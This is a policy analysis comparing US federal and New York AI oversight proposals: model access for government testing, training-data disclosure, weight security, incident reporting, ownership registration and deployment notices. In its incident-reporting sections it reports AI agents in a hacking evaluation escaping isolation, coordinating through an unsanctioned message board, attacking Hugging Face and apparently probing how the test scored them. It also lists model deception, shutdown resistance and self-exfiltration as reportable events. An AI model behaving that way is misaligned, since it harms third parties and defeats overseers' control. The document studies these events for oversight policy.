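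The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers can decline to join a voluntary scheme. Before the order, NIST had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but not every frontier company had signed one.

| | S.2938 | S.5061 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Energy Department | NSA | Federal government, with the NSA deciding which models qualify |
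| Materials | Code, training data, weights, implementation, technical details | Weights and what is needed to run them | "Access", undefined |
| Timing | On request, with no deadline | At least 21 days before release | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What the developer receives | Formal report on risks | Security guidance | Test assessments, as appropriate |
| Can the developer refuse? | No | No | Yes |
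| Must the model pass? | No | No | No |

### Training data

S.2938 is the only one of these three measures that names training data, and the other registry and notification bills contain little about it. The disclosure statement in the House FRONTIER Act has no heading for data or weights, and the transparency report has none for data sources. The bill lists weights, training data and source code together only in its clause on state law, which would bar states from requiring developers to provide them for safety audits.

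S.5616 would not have required an inventory of data either. The bill mentions "types of data" only as one feature the government's evaluation could assess. The Under Secretary could have asked for more during a review.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act takes a different approach, making developers describe their data to the public. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 8094 with Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs. He and Representative Anna Eshoo had introduced a bill of the same name in December 2023, which lapsed with the 118th Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, a year to write disclosure rules. The rules would apply 90 days later and would have to cover:

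- the sources of training data, how the company collects it, and whether and how it collects and keeps data while people use the model;
- the size and composition of the training data in broad terms, including languages and demographic information;
- the company's procedures for data governance;
- the model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, past edits, version, release date and knowledge cutoff, and the company's procedures for monitoring and responding to incidents;
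- the languages the model supports;
- efforts to align the model with NIST's risk management framework, a similar federally approved standard or a company's own specification for model behaviour;
- performance on public or industry benchmarks, including precautions on risky questions in 12 areas, such as medicine, weapons, elections and hiring;
- the computational power used to train and operate the model.

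Filings under S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act do not include the last item. Under H.R. 8094, Example AI might have to publish its compute figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the FTC could accept something less exact because the bill requires only "information on" compute.

A company would be covered if its model performed at a high level on tasks that could pose a significant risk, had more than 10 million monthly users or more than 10 million monthly downloads, or was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The other criteria would cover many models below the compute threshold. A company that built on another covered developer's model would link to that developer's disclosures, if those complied with the rules, and report any significant changes it made.

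H.R. 8094 would not create a registry, since companies would not have to register before operating. But the FTC would publish the disclosures in one place on its website, in machine-readable form, which outsiders could use as a list of models. They would probably learn more about each model from it than from either actual registry.

The bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the phrase. If publishing the weights and code were enough, a company that did so could avoid describing its training data. The FTC would probably have to decide whether "fully" means that the data must be open too.

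From the public summary required by H.R. 8094, a novelist might learn that Example AI trained on a large collection of pirated books, or a hospital might learn that the data contained few medical texts in Spanish. But readers could not check the summary. Under S.2938, Energy Department officials could check it against the data itself, but the novelist and the hospital might never learn what they found. The TRAIN Act (S.2455), listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), is narrower. It would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to help find out which of their works a developer had used.

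### Arguments over access

Hawley and Blumenthal want Congress to base any permanent regulation on tests that the government has carried out or overseen. Hawley complains that the risks of AI are "unchecked and underreported", according to Biometric Update. The senators' case rests on the fact that an honest company report can still miss a dangerous ability, because the company's testers did not try hard enough to find it or the model behaved differently under test. A second team can discover the missed ability only by testing the model.

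The FRONTIER Act's auditors and licensed verifiers could do some of this work instead of a government team, and the developer could require auditors to work on its premises without copying anything. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings about a very large developer. This would allow some independent checking without sending the weights to a federal agency, but the tester would still be a private organisation with the developer as its client.

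Classified tests are harder to arrange this way because the government does not want to show a company its questions about nuclear weapons, and the company does not want to hand over its weights. One side has to trust the other with its secret unless officials with security clearances can run the tests in a sealed-off part of the company's facilities. None of the three access measures expressly provides for that compromise, although the agencies could agree to it under the executive order.

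The risk of theft is the most serious objection to handing over weights. Every additional copy gives spies another target, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Giving the NSA a copy would raise the total risk because the developer would still have its own, even though the NSA has long experience of protecting secrets and may well have better security than a young company. The objection is much weaker for a model whose weights the developer is about to publish, since a thief would get them only a few weeks early.

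Companies also fear for their trade secrets. Training code and data would be especially useful to a competitor, and officials sometimes leave government to work for one. Federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, but former officials would still remember the training methods they had seen. Of the three measures, Executive Order 14409 has the most explicit protections. It makes access subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A voluntary scheme needs such terms to attract companies, but a mandatory one could include them too. Leaving out training code and data, as S.5061 does, would also reduce the risk.

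Agency capacity may be the hardest of these problems to fix through better drafting. S.5616 would have authorised $50 million for its review office, while S.2938 authorises no funding and Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets. The FRONTIER Act would not require its new office to test models, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists enough other work to occupy a substantial staff, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and writing several sets of rules. The Energy Department at least has supercomputers and experience in national security research. The NSA might be able to run automated tests of a model's hacking abilities within 21 days, but it probably could not recruit 80 people for a biology exercise in that time.

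An agency could start testing earlier, on unfinished versions, or concentrate on the abilities that only it can assess. Even then, some dangers would emerge only after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, considers testing before deployment important but insufficient, and wants to combine it with reports of harm from models already in use.

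## Security measures and incident reports

The risk of theft makes companies reluctant to give the government their model weights, but it also gives the government a reason to ask how well companies protect their own copies. Suppose Example AI keeps its weights on encrypted drives and requires two employees to approve any copy. It could describe these measures to an agency, report whether they meet an outside standard, or report an incident, such as someone copying the weights without approval on 3 December.

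Officials can learn what a company does from a description of its security measures, but they must judge for themselves whether those measures are enough. A compliance report makes that judgement easier and lets officials compare companies, but it is only as useful as the standard it is based on. A breach report shows how the protections worked in practice, but a company can report only the breaches it notices, so the company with the worst monitoring may report the fewest.

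### Descriptions and standards

The 2023 executive order called for developers to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting both the training process and the finished weights. Under S.5616, a Senate bill, developers would instead have had to implement cybersecurity standards and report to the new review office on how they had done so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with other agencies, was to "develop or identify" these standards to safeguard weights "and other sensitive information". The office's procedures could have included ways to verify the reports, but the bill did not require this.

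CISA could have saved time by adopting an existing standard. The bill set no deadline for the agency's standard but gave the office a year to set up reporting procedures, so the procedures could have been ready before there was any standard to report on. The duty to safeguard models also had no exception for published weights. Unless CISA made one, a small company that fine-tuned a publicly available model might have had to safeguard its version even if it planned to publish that version too.

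The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to explain, in a public frontier AI framework, how it uses cybersecurity to protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". To avoid helping thieves, Example AI might publish only that it encrypts the weights and limits access to them.

The annual audit would check whether the company did what it described. If the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks included, for example, approval of every copy by two people, the published account would also be partly a compliance report.

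The laboratory that had spent $3 billion but earned nothing would not need a framework, so it would not have to publish anything about its security, although a foreign intelligence service might want its weights as much as it wants Example AI's.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (S.5061, 2026) would not require companies to disclose anything about security. Its new risk board would recommend cybersecurity measures and develop ways for companies to evaluate risks from staff with access to their systems, but companies could ignore both. The bill would also have the NSA run a pilot programme for at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that supply the federal government. This could help a company more than filing a report would, because the company might learn that a particular foreign group was trying to get into its systems.

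### Physical security and the training run

None of these bills explicitly requires developers to disclose their physical security measures. This omission is significant because Example AI's active parameters would fit on a pocket-sized drive that an employee or intruder could carry out of the building. S.5616 and the FRONTIER Act refer only to cybersecurity. Computer security standards often cover access to server rooms, so officials might have included physical security anyway.

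Protection of the training run has also mostly disappeared. The standards in S.5616 might have covered training data as "other sensitive information", but they were meant to safeguard information, which does not clearly include preventing sabotage. The bill's separate red-teaming standards would have applied during training, but their purpose was to reduce weapons and cyber risks from the model itself.

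The FRONTIER Act refers to unauthorised modification of weights. If a saboteur slipped corrupted text into the training data, the company's own training process would modify the weights, so Example AI could argue that it did not have to describe its defences against such an attack or report one as tampering. The bill's definition of weights also covers only those in a frontier model, so it might not protect Example AI's weights during roughly the first 19 days of training.

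Both subjects are now explicitly covered only by voluntary advice. The June House draft would have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish physical and cybersecurity guidance for people who maintain training systems, including advice on corrupted data. The July bill dropped that provision. S.5061 would have CISA bring companies and others together to develop best practices against foreign sabotage of training data, software and computers.

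| Text | Disclosure about protections | Physical security | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Description sent to the government | Included | Included |
| S.5616 | Report on compliance with CISA's standards | Not named | Not named |
| June 2026 draft | Published account of weight security | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance |
| FRONTIER Act | Published account of weight security | Not named | Not named |
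| S.5061 | None required | Not named | Voluntary best practices |

It would be reasonable to keep the details of locks and guards out of a public document, but that does not explain leaving them out of a confidential filing. The case for including the training run is even stronger, because a hidden flaw introduced during training could end up in every copy of the model, and tests might not find it.

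### Incidents under the FRONTIER Act

S.5616 had no express duty to report a breach, although CISA might have included one in its standards. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer, including those too small to register, to report a "critical safety incident". The bill defines this as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them without authorisation;
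- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk.

The clause on weights has no minimum level of seriousness. If an Example AI engineer opened the weights without permission but copied nothing, the company would have to report it. It would not have to report a sophisticated theft attempt that failed at the last step, even though officials might learn much more from the attempt.

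The bill does not define loss of control. It could mean that a model got out of its restricted test environment, which developers may have to report fairly often, or that the company could no longer shut the model down, which would be an emergency. The Under Secretary can require additional information in reports, but a clearer definition in the bill would help companies more.

The June draft had a shorter list, with no clause on deception or catastrophic harm, but it did include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". On a literal reading, Example AI would have had to report every time it discovered that a user had got around its biology filter, which could mean thousands of reports. The July bill removed this clause, so Example AI would not have to report a failed filter unless the failure led to one of the listed incidents. The change makes the duty easier to meet, but the Under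 Secretary could miss a pattern of failures that came before a serious attack.

The June draft gave a developer 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. The July bill allows 72 hours from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If Example AI had good evidence at noon on 7 December that an outsider had copied its weights, it would have to report by noon on 10 December, even if it was still investigating. Under the June draft, it could have waited until 22 December.

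Both texts require developers to report an incident to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 72-hour rule for reports to the Under Secretary applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. Read literally, this might mean that the report to law enforcement replaces the one to the Under Secretary, who would then not hear directly about the most urgent incidents. The sponsors probably want both reports, and a small amendment could make this clear.

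A report to the Under Secretary must give the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It must include information about the incident, but the bill does not specifically require the cause, the victims or what the company did in response. The Under Secretary could add such items by regulation. After an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order an assessment by a licensed verifier, but the bill provides no equivalent for smaller companies.

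States could not easily fill these gaps, because the bill would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for incident reporting. The bill defines incident reporting to include "material failure of a safety mitigation", so a state could not require developers to report failed filters, even though the federal bill no longer requires it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed broader reporting requirements for developers. His House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), whose text is dated 23 June 2026, would give developers up to seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that reportable activity has occurred. The Secretary of Commerce could shorten this period and would have to require faster reports where there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

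The bill has no compute threshold. Within 180 days, the Secretary would set capability or other thresholds and designate the models and developers the bill covers. This could produce something like a list of frontier models without requiring developers to register. However, a company might be unsure whether the bill covered a new model that the Secretary had not yet designated.

Developers would have to report:

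- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to deceive its operators, evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks;
- an unprompted demonstration that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if this could have serious security implications;
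- abilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they otherwise could not;
- near misses, where only luck or someone else's actions prevented serious harm.

The Secretary could add further categories by regulation.

Much of this list covers what a model can do, so a developer might have to report even when nothing had gone wrong. Suppose Example AI finished its biology exercise on 10 December and judged that the 24-point increase showed a serious weapons risk. If the Secretary had designated the model, the company would have to report the ability by 17 December. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would publish the assessment when it released the model on 1 March. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous test result more than ten weeks earlier under the incident bill, when the company could still strengthen the filter before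 any customer used the model.

The reports would also contain more useful information than those under the FRONTIER Act. The developer would have to describe, as far as it knew, the incident or ability, when the developer discovered it, any suspected attacker, the weakness or failed safeguard involved, and the implications for national security or public safety. It would send further reports as it learned more, including about its efforts to reduce the risk.

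In return, Moran would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, and would bar governments from using the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Governments could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty itself. A developer would also remain liable for an incident if others could prove their case with independently obtained information.

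Aviation safety programmes offer similar protection, because people are more willing to report mistakes if they will not be punished for it. The ban on regulatory use goes further. If a report revealed that Example AI stored its weights carelessly, the Commerce Department might have to show that it was preventing a security risk before it could use the report to demand better storage. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable limit on the use of incident reports.

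Moran combines this protection with stronger powers to enforce reporting. The Secretary could demand records, issue subpoenas and conduct investigations to check whether a company had complied, and could fine it up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days at most |
| Failed but credible theft of weights | No | No | Yes |
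| Failed safeguard, no harm | Yes | Not by itself | If only luck prevented serious harm |
| Deception of the developer | Not by name | If it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes, with an exception for some tests |
| Dangerous ability found in testing | No | Not as an incident | Yes |

### A voluntary database

Incident reporting would be voluntary under S.5061. Within a year of enactment, NIST would set up a way for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to share information about confirmed or suspected incidents. It would also create a public database drawing on these submissions and public reports.

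The definitions are broad. A safety incident is an event that "materially increases the risk" of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. That definition could cover the failed filter that the FRONTIER Act leaves out. NIST would publish non-binding examples of what counts as a material increase and identify the causes of incidents it reviewed.

A voluntary system can collect reports from victims and researchers as well as developers, and companies may be more candid when they are not filing under threat of a fine. But a company has little reason to report an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about. The US Senate bill would keep submissions confidential and require NIST to anonymise those affected unless they agree to be named. NIST would also have to consult the developer or provider before publishing information about a safety incident. The bill does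 not specify whether a developer whose model caused the harm counts as "affected", so readers might not learn whose model it was.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, which the company disclosed on 16 July, is a useful test of these definitions. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them.

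If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the models had exceeded its compute threshold, loss of control would have been the clearest reason to report. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they attacked another company. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could still stop the agents, but it took about a week to find out what they were doing. Unlike the clause on deception, the clause on loss of control has no exception for tests.

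It is less certain that OpenAI would have had to report the behaviour as deception. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. But getting around isolation does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

The other two clauses fit less well. The attack does not appear to have caused harm anywhere near the bill's catastrophic level. The clause on weights would have applied if the agents had gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own weights. If they had reached another developer's frontier weights on Hugging Face, that developer would have had to report the breach, but OpenAI might not have had to, because the duty covers incidents involving a company's own models.

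Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer would have to report that its model had gained unauthorised access to another company's systems if the Secretary had designated the model. OpenAI might have claimed the exception for behaviour that a test deliberately elicits. But that exception applies only if the test is the sole cause and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in ordinary use. Even if the exception had applied, OpenAI would probably have had to report the model's hacking ability.

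If the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, 27 July under Moran's bill and 4 August under the June draft. It publicly acknowledged its agents' role about five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, before any of these deadlines. Most of the delay came from working out who was responsible, and a reporting deadline would do little to speed that up unless the developer monitors its agents closely. Hugging Face could have alerted the Under Secretary sooner through the FRONTIER Act's channel for reports from the public, but the Under Secretary would not have had to review its report.

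A registry entry alone would have disclosed almost none of this. OpenAI's entry under the FRONTIER Act would have identified the company as a large frontier developer and given officials a contact, and the attack would not have changed that entry. Warner's registry would list only publicly available models, so it would have omitted any unreleased model involved in the attack.

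## Ownership, identity and contacts

A company's registry entry under the FRONTIER Act would mostly have identified the company and its owners. The 2023 executive order instead called for reports on who owned and who held a model's weights.

If Example AI kept its weights on a cloud company's servers, it would have had to report that under the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to name its larger shareholders but not the cloud company.

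The difference matters for security. A developer with only American shareholders might keep a copy of its weights in a data centre abroad, which officials could learn from a report under the order but not from the FRONTIER Act's form. If a developer kept every copy of its weights in Virginia but its largest shareholder was a foreign company, officials could learn about the shareholder only from the form.

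### The registration form

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill lists the contents of the disclosure statement in section 4(k)(2). A large developer would have to give:

- its identity and all the names under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of every office it has in the United States;
- its owners, under different rules for private and public companies;
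- the names and contact details of a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact, the first of whom would handle inquiries under the Act.

The form would require nothing else, so a company could complete it without naming any of its models. The Under Secretary would prescribe the statement's "form and manner" and could issue rules on formats and procedures, but probably couldn't add new questions.

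The business names would help officials connect a well-known product to the company legally responsible for it. The list of offices would only have to include American addresses, so a developer with its headquarters in California and a large research laboratory in London would not have to list the laboratory.

A private or closely held company would have to name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or who did in the past five years. Former owners of a predecessor company would count too, so a developer could not hide them by moving its business into a new company. A publicly traded company would have to name only current owners of 50 percent or more.

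A beneficial owner is the person or entity that ultimately holds an ownership interest, regardless of whose name is on the shares. If Example AI's founder held shares through a family trust, the company would have to name the founder. But the bill does not define the term, and other laws define it differently. Under federal securities rules, anyone with the power to vote shares or decide when to sell them is a beneficial owner, so a fund manager can qualify even if all the profits go to clients.

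The sponsors do not explain why the threshold for public companies is ten times as high. One likely reason is that securities law already requires anyone with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to report the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This reason is weaker for a developer listed only on a foreign exchange, where officials would depend on local disclosure rules.

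Developers would also pay a fee, which the Under Secretary would set high enough to cover the cost of running the registry. The fee is not meant to pay for the office's other work, such as reviewing incident reports.

### Renewal and the sale of a model

If a material change or the transfer of a frontier model required a developer to renew its statement early, the developer would have to renew it by the date of the change. This could be difficult when the change happens outside the company. If a foreign group bought one of Example AI's investors, Example AI might find out weeks later, when its statement was already out of date. The daily penalty for operating without a current statement has no express exception for changes the developer did not know about.

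The transfer rule is the only part of the registration clause that concerns model ownership. If Example AI sold its model to another company on 1 June 2027, it would have to renew its statement by that day. But the statement has no field for the model or the buyer. The renewed version could therefore be identical to the old one, although officials might guess from the timing that something had happened.

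The buyer might not have to register either, because the duty applies only to companies that train frontier models. The weights could then belong to a company that was not on the public list. Licensing the model to a partner or storing a copy with a new cloud provider would not trigger a renewal, because Example AI would still own the weights.

### Which owners Example AI would name

Suppose Example AI's founder owns 12 percent of the company, an investor owns 6 percent and a fund owns 4 percent. Employees and small investors own the rest, with less than 5 percent each. Another investor sold a 7 percent stake two years ago. If Example AI filed its first statement on 30 November 2026, and listed its shares on an American stock exchange the following June without any of these stakes changing, it would report the following:

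| Holder | Stake | Statement while private | Statement after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 12 percent | Named | Not named |
| Investor | 6 percent | Named | Not named |
| Fund | 4 percent | Not named, unless it had 5 percent or more in the past five years | Not named |
| Former investor | Sold 7 percent two years ago | Named | Not named |

The first statement would cover only 18 percent of the company's current shares. It would not have to include the size of each stake, so the founder and the investor would look equally important. It would also not have to include anyone's nationality.

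If the fund had owned 8 percent three years earlier, Example AI would have to name it as a former 5 percent owner, even if the fund had never sold a share. A young company usually issues new shares when it raises money, which reduces existing shareholders' percentages. The look-back rule would therefore cover many early investors in a fast-growing company.

Other cases depend on the missing definition. If one manager ran both this fund and another that held 3 percent, the manager would control 7 percent of the shares. Example AI would have to name the manager under the securities rules, but it could argue that each fund's clients were the real owners and that none of them owned as much as 5 percent.

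There is a smaller uncertainty about the former investor, because current owners include "persons or entities" but former owners include only "persons". Federal statutes normally count companies as persons, so Example AI should still name the former investor. But a company that wanted to leave out a former corporate owner could point to the difference in wording.

A nonprofit parent is harder to fit into the form. If a nonprofit owned 3 percent of Example AI but could appoint the whole board, it would control the company, but Example AI might not have to name it because its stake would be below the threshold. If it owned 30 percent, Example AI would name it, but officials would not learn who ran it, because a nonprofit has directors and no shareholders. If the nonprofit developed the model itself, it would not clearly be privately held or publicly traded, and might have no owners to report.

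If Example AI listed its shares on a stock exchange, its next statement would name no owners, since nobody has 50 percent. Officials would still have the earlier statement and could look up the founder and the 6 percent investor in securities filings, but those filings would not normally cover the former investor.

The 50 percent rule can also miss someone who controls a listed company. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta but a much smaller share of its stock. If "interest" means a share of the stock, Meta could truthfully file a statement that lists no owners.

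Many developers are subsidiaries, and both ownership rules can apply to them. If a listed company owned all of Example AI, both rules would apply because Example AI would be a private company with a publicly traded parent. It would have to name the parent under either rule. But someone who owned 8 percent of the parent would indirectly own 8 percent of Example AI, which is enough to require disclosure under the private-company rule but not under the public-company rule. The bill does not specify which rule takes priority.

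### New York's form

The June draft had no registration form, but New York already had one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the entire original article. Section 1428 of the new version, on disclosure by large frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

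The two forms are nearly the same. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires private companies to name owners of 5 percent or more, with the same five-year look-back, and public companies to name owners of 50 percent or more. Both forms require three contacts, and both oddly require the statement to "identify" the developer's "identity". New York's text calls the developer "such owner" in several places where the House bill has "such developer". "Such owner" may be left over from an older law.

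It is therefore very likely that the House drafters followed New York's form, either directly or through Illinois' similar bill. They changed some of the details:

| | FRONTIER Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regular renewal | Every year | Every two years |
| Early renewal | Transfer of a model or material change | The same |
| Offices to list | In the United States | In New York |
| Other information | No express power to require it | "All the information required by the office" |
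| Costs that developers cover | Running the registry | Administering the whole RAISE Act article |

New York's power to require other information could matter most, because the state office could add questions about an owner's nationality or voting rights without a new law. The information on the federal form would be current more often, but the Under Secretary would probably have to ask Congress to add any questions.

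The laws also differ on who must file. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's amendment replaced the compute test for large developers with a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act would use revenue and AI spending. Example AI would meet both tests. New York's law covers large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state, so Example AI would have to file there if it released its model to New Yorkers on 1 March 2027. For such companies, the federal form would mostly repeat information the state already had.

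It is unclear whether the federal form would replace New York's. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan lists New York's RAISE Act among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause is "aimed at". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) likewise reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to federalise the New York law. But the clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, and a list of shareholders does not obviously belong to any of these, so a developer might have to file both forms. According to Broadband Breakfast, the revised version that Trahan outlined in November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. This could preserve New York's power to ask for more.

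### The owners of foreign customers

Under S.5616, model developers would not have had to report their owners. The U.S. Senate bill mentions beneficial ownership only in its rules for companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power. They would have had to follow know-your-customer standards, similar to the checks banks make before opening an account, when dealing with foreign customers. For each one, they would have collected:

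- the customer's name and, where relevant, its internet address;
- the place where the customer would use the product;
- information on the customer's beneficial ownership;
- anything else that two Commerce Department officials considered appropriate.

Sellers would have kept most of this information themselves. They would have reported to the new review office on how they were following the standards, and on customers or transactions that could pose a national security risk. The office would therefore have depended on sellers to recognise a suspicious owner.

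The checks would not have applied to American customers, including any company organised under American law. If a Chinese developer had set up a Delaware company and rented chips through it, the cloud provider would not have had to find out who owned the company. The bill also set no ownership percentage, so the office would have had to decide the smallest stake sellers should record.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, illustrates why the government might want these checks. The company faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, on 23 November 2026. A week earlier, the department had issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data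 centres abroad.

Under S.5616, a company selling chips to Megaspeed would have had to record who owned Megaspeed. That could have revealed a hidden Chinese owner, but not which developers were renting the chips. To identify the developers, officials would have needed information about Megaspeed's customers and a law that applied to a cloud provider in Singapore.

Warner's S.5061 does not name ownership as an item that developers must report, though NIST could add it to the registry entries.

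### What owners' names can and cannot show

Collecting owners' names could serve national security because a foreign shareholder might use its influence to obtain model weights or learn about a company's security. CFIUS already reviews some foreign investments, but a regularly updated list could help officials notice owners they had not known about. The form would serve this purpose poorly for listed companies, and even for private ones it leaves out nationality, voting rights and board seats. A foreign government with 4 percent of Example AI and a seat on its board would not appear on the form.

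Ownership and contact details are better suited to accountability, because officials need to know which legal entity to fine, whom to call about an incident, and whether a new company is an old one under a different name. Owners' names could also help officials check whether a developer had counted its affiliates' revenue and spending. But a company that wrongly left out a rich parent's revenue might not register at all, so officials would not receive the form naming the parent.

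None of this information measures risk. Example AI's disclosure statement would be the same whether or not its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two companies with the same shareholders could have very different safety practices. This is a good argument against treating registration as a safety measure, but it gives little reason not to collect the information. A company could assemble it in a few days, and the FRONTIER Act would combine disclosure with other duties. Requiring each owner's country, ownership percentage and voting rights would add little work and make the form much more useful for detecting foreign control.

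## Deployment plans and internal use

Example AI's disclosure statement would look the same whether the company planned to offer its model to three hospitals or let anyone download it, even though those plans greatly affect the risk. In the biology exercise, people scored 33 percent with Example AI's filter on and 54 percent with it off. If customers can reach the model only through the company's website, the filter stays on and 33 percent is the better guide to the risk. If the company publishes the weights, 54 percent is the better guide because anyone can run the model without the filter.

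A deployment plan states, before release, when a developer will offer a model, to whom and on what terms. No federal proposal since 2023 has clearly required a complete one. S.5616 would have required developers to give notice before release but not to disclose the terms. The FRONTIER Act would require them to disclose some of the terms, but would let them do so on release day.

### From a licence to a notice

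The 2023 executive order covered planned training and development but not planned releases. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had released a month earlier would have made licences depend on a pre-deployment testing programme. But the senators seem to have meant to license companies, so a licensed developer could perhaps have released successive models without notifying the oversight body each time.

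The framework four senators proposed in April 2024 would have required a licence for each model. According to the text in AGORA's archive, a developer would "undergo evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release". The evaluation would consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Licences would come in tiers, so a developer could release a low-risk model as open source but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers or restricted public use. The framework would apply only to models "still yet to be developed", according to the announcement from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed, so companies could have kept selling their existing products without a licence.

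The senators did not list what an applicant would file. An application would probably have had to include a deployment plan, because an official would have needed to know how widely the developer wanted to share the model before choosing a tier. Example AI might have received a licence to offer the filtered model on its website but not to publish the weights.

The U.S. Senate's S.5616 replaced the licence with a written notice and the findings of the government's evaluation. The bill does not require the notice to include a release date, the intended customers or the terms of use. Example AI could have sent the findings with a one-sentence letter saying that it intended to deploy the model. The Under Secretary could have asked for more through the office's reporting procedures or during a review. Officials would have had to ask whether customers could remove the filter before they could judge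 whether it was a sufficient safeguard.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has since proposed a stricter form of licensing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), her National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every 10 years. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

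### Whether a developer would have to wait

The 90-day limit on a review under S.5616 would run from the day the Under Secretary accepted the developer's notice. The bill does not define acceptance, so the office might withhold it until it had the test findings. After the review, the office would have five days to tell the developer the result, including any decision to prohibit the model. The developer could ask for a second review, which would take up to another 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

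The bill's only express ban on deployment, in section 9(a), covers a model "that has been prohibited from deployment". Read literally, the bill would let Example AI release the model hours after sending its notice.

Some evidence supports a stricter reading of the bill. It calls the process a "pre-deployment review", and a power to prohibit deployment makes most sense before a model is released. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024), from Senator Angus King's office, likewise describes a 90-day window for reviewing a model's safeguards. But the sponsors meant their presumption of approval "to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment", which fits poorly with an automatic three-month delay. Knowingly violating section 9(a) could also bring up to 10 years in prison, so a court would probably be reluctant to extend it to models that nobody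 had yet prohibited.

The literal reading therefore seems stronger, but a regulation requiring notice at least 95 days before release would have left time for a full review and its result.

The sponsors' comparison with CFIUS also helps show why the gap matters. Companies can often complete a foreign investment before CFIUS clears it, and the president can later order the buyer to sell. Officials could similarly make Example AI switch off a model on its own servers, but they could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

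### The registry entry in S.5061

The U.S. Senate's S.5061 requires a provider to register a frontier model before introducing it into commerce, but sets no minimum interval between the two. A provider could therefore register a model on the morning of its release. The bill lets NIST's director write registry rules for any purpose the director considers necessary, so NIST could require the entry to include a release date or a description of the intended users.

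The only item the bill names is an attestation about whether the provider submitted the model to the NSA's test-bed. This gives little information about the release, because a provider could truthfully attest to submitting a model that the NSA had not started testing. The bill also directs NIST to create a procedure for making the attestation, but does not expressly require every provider to use it.

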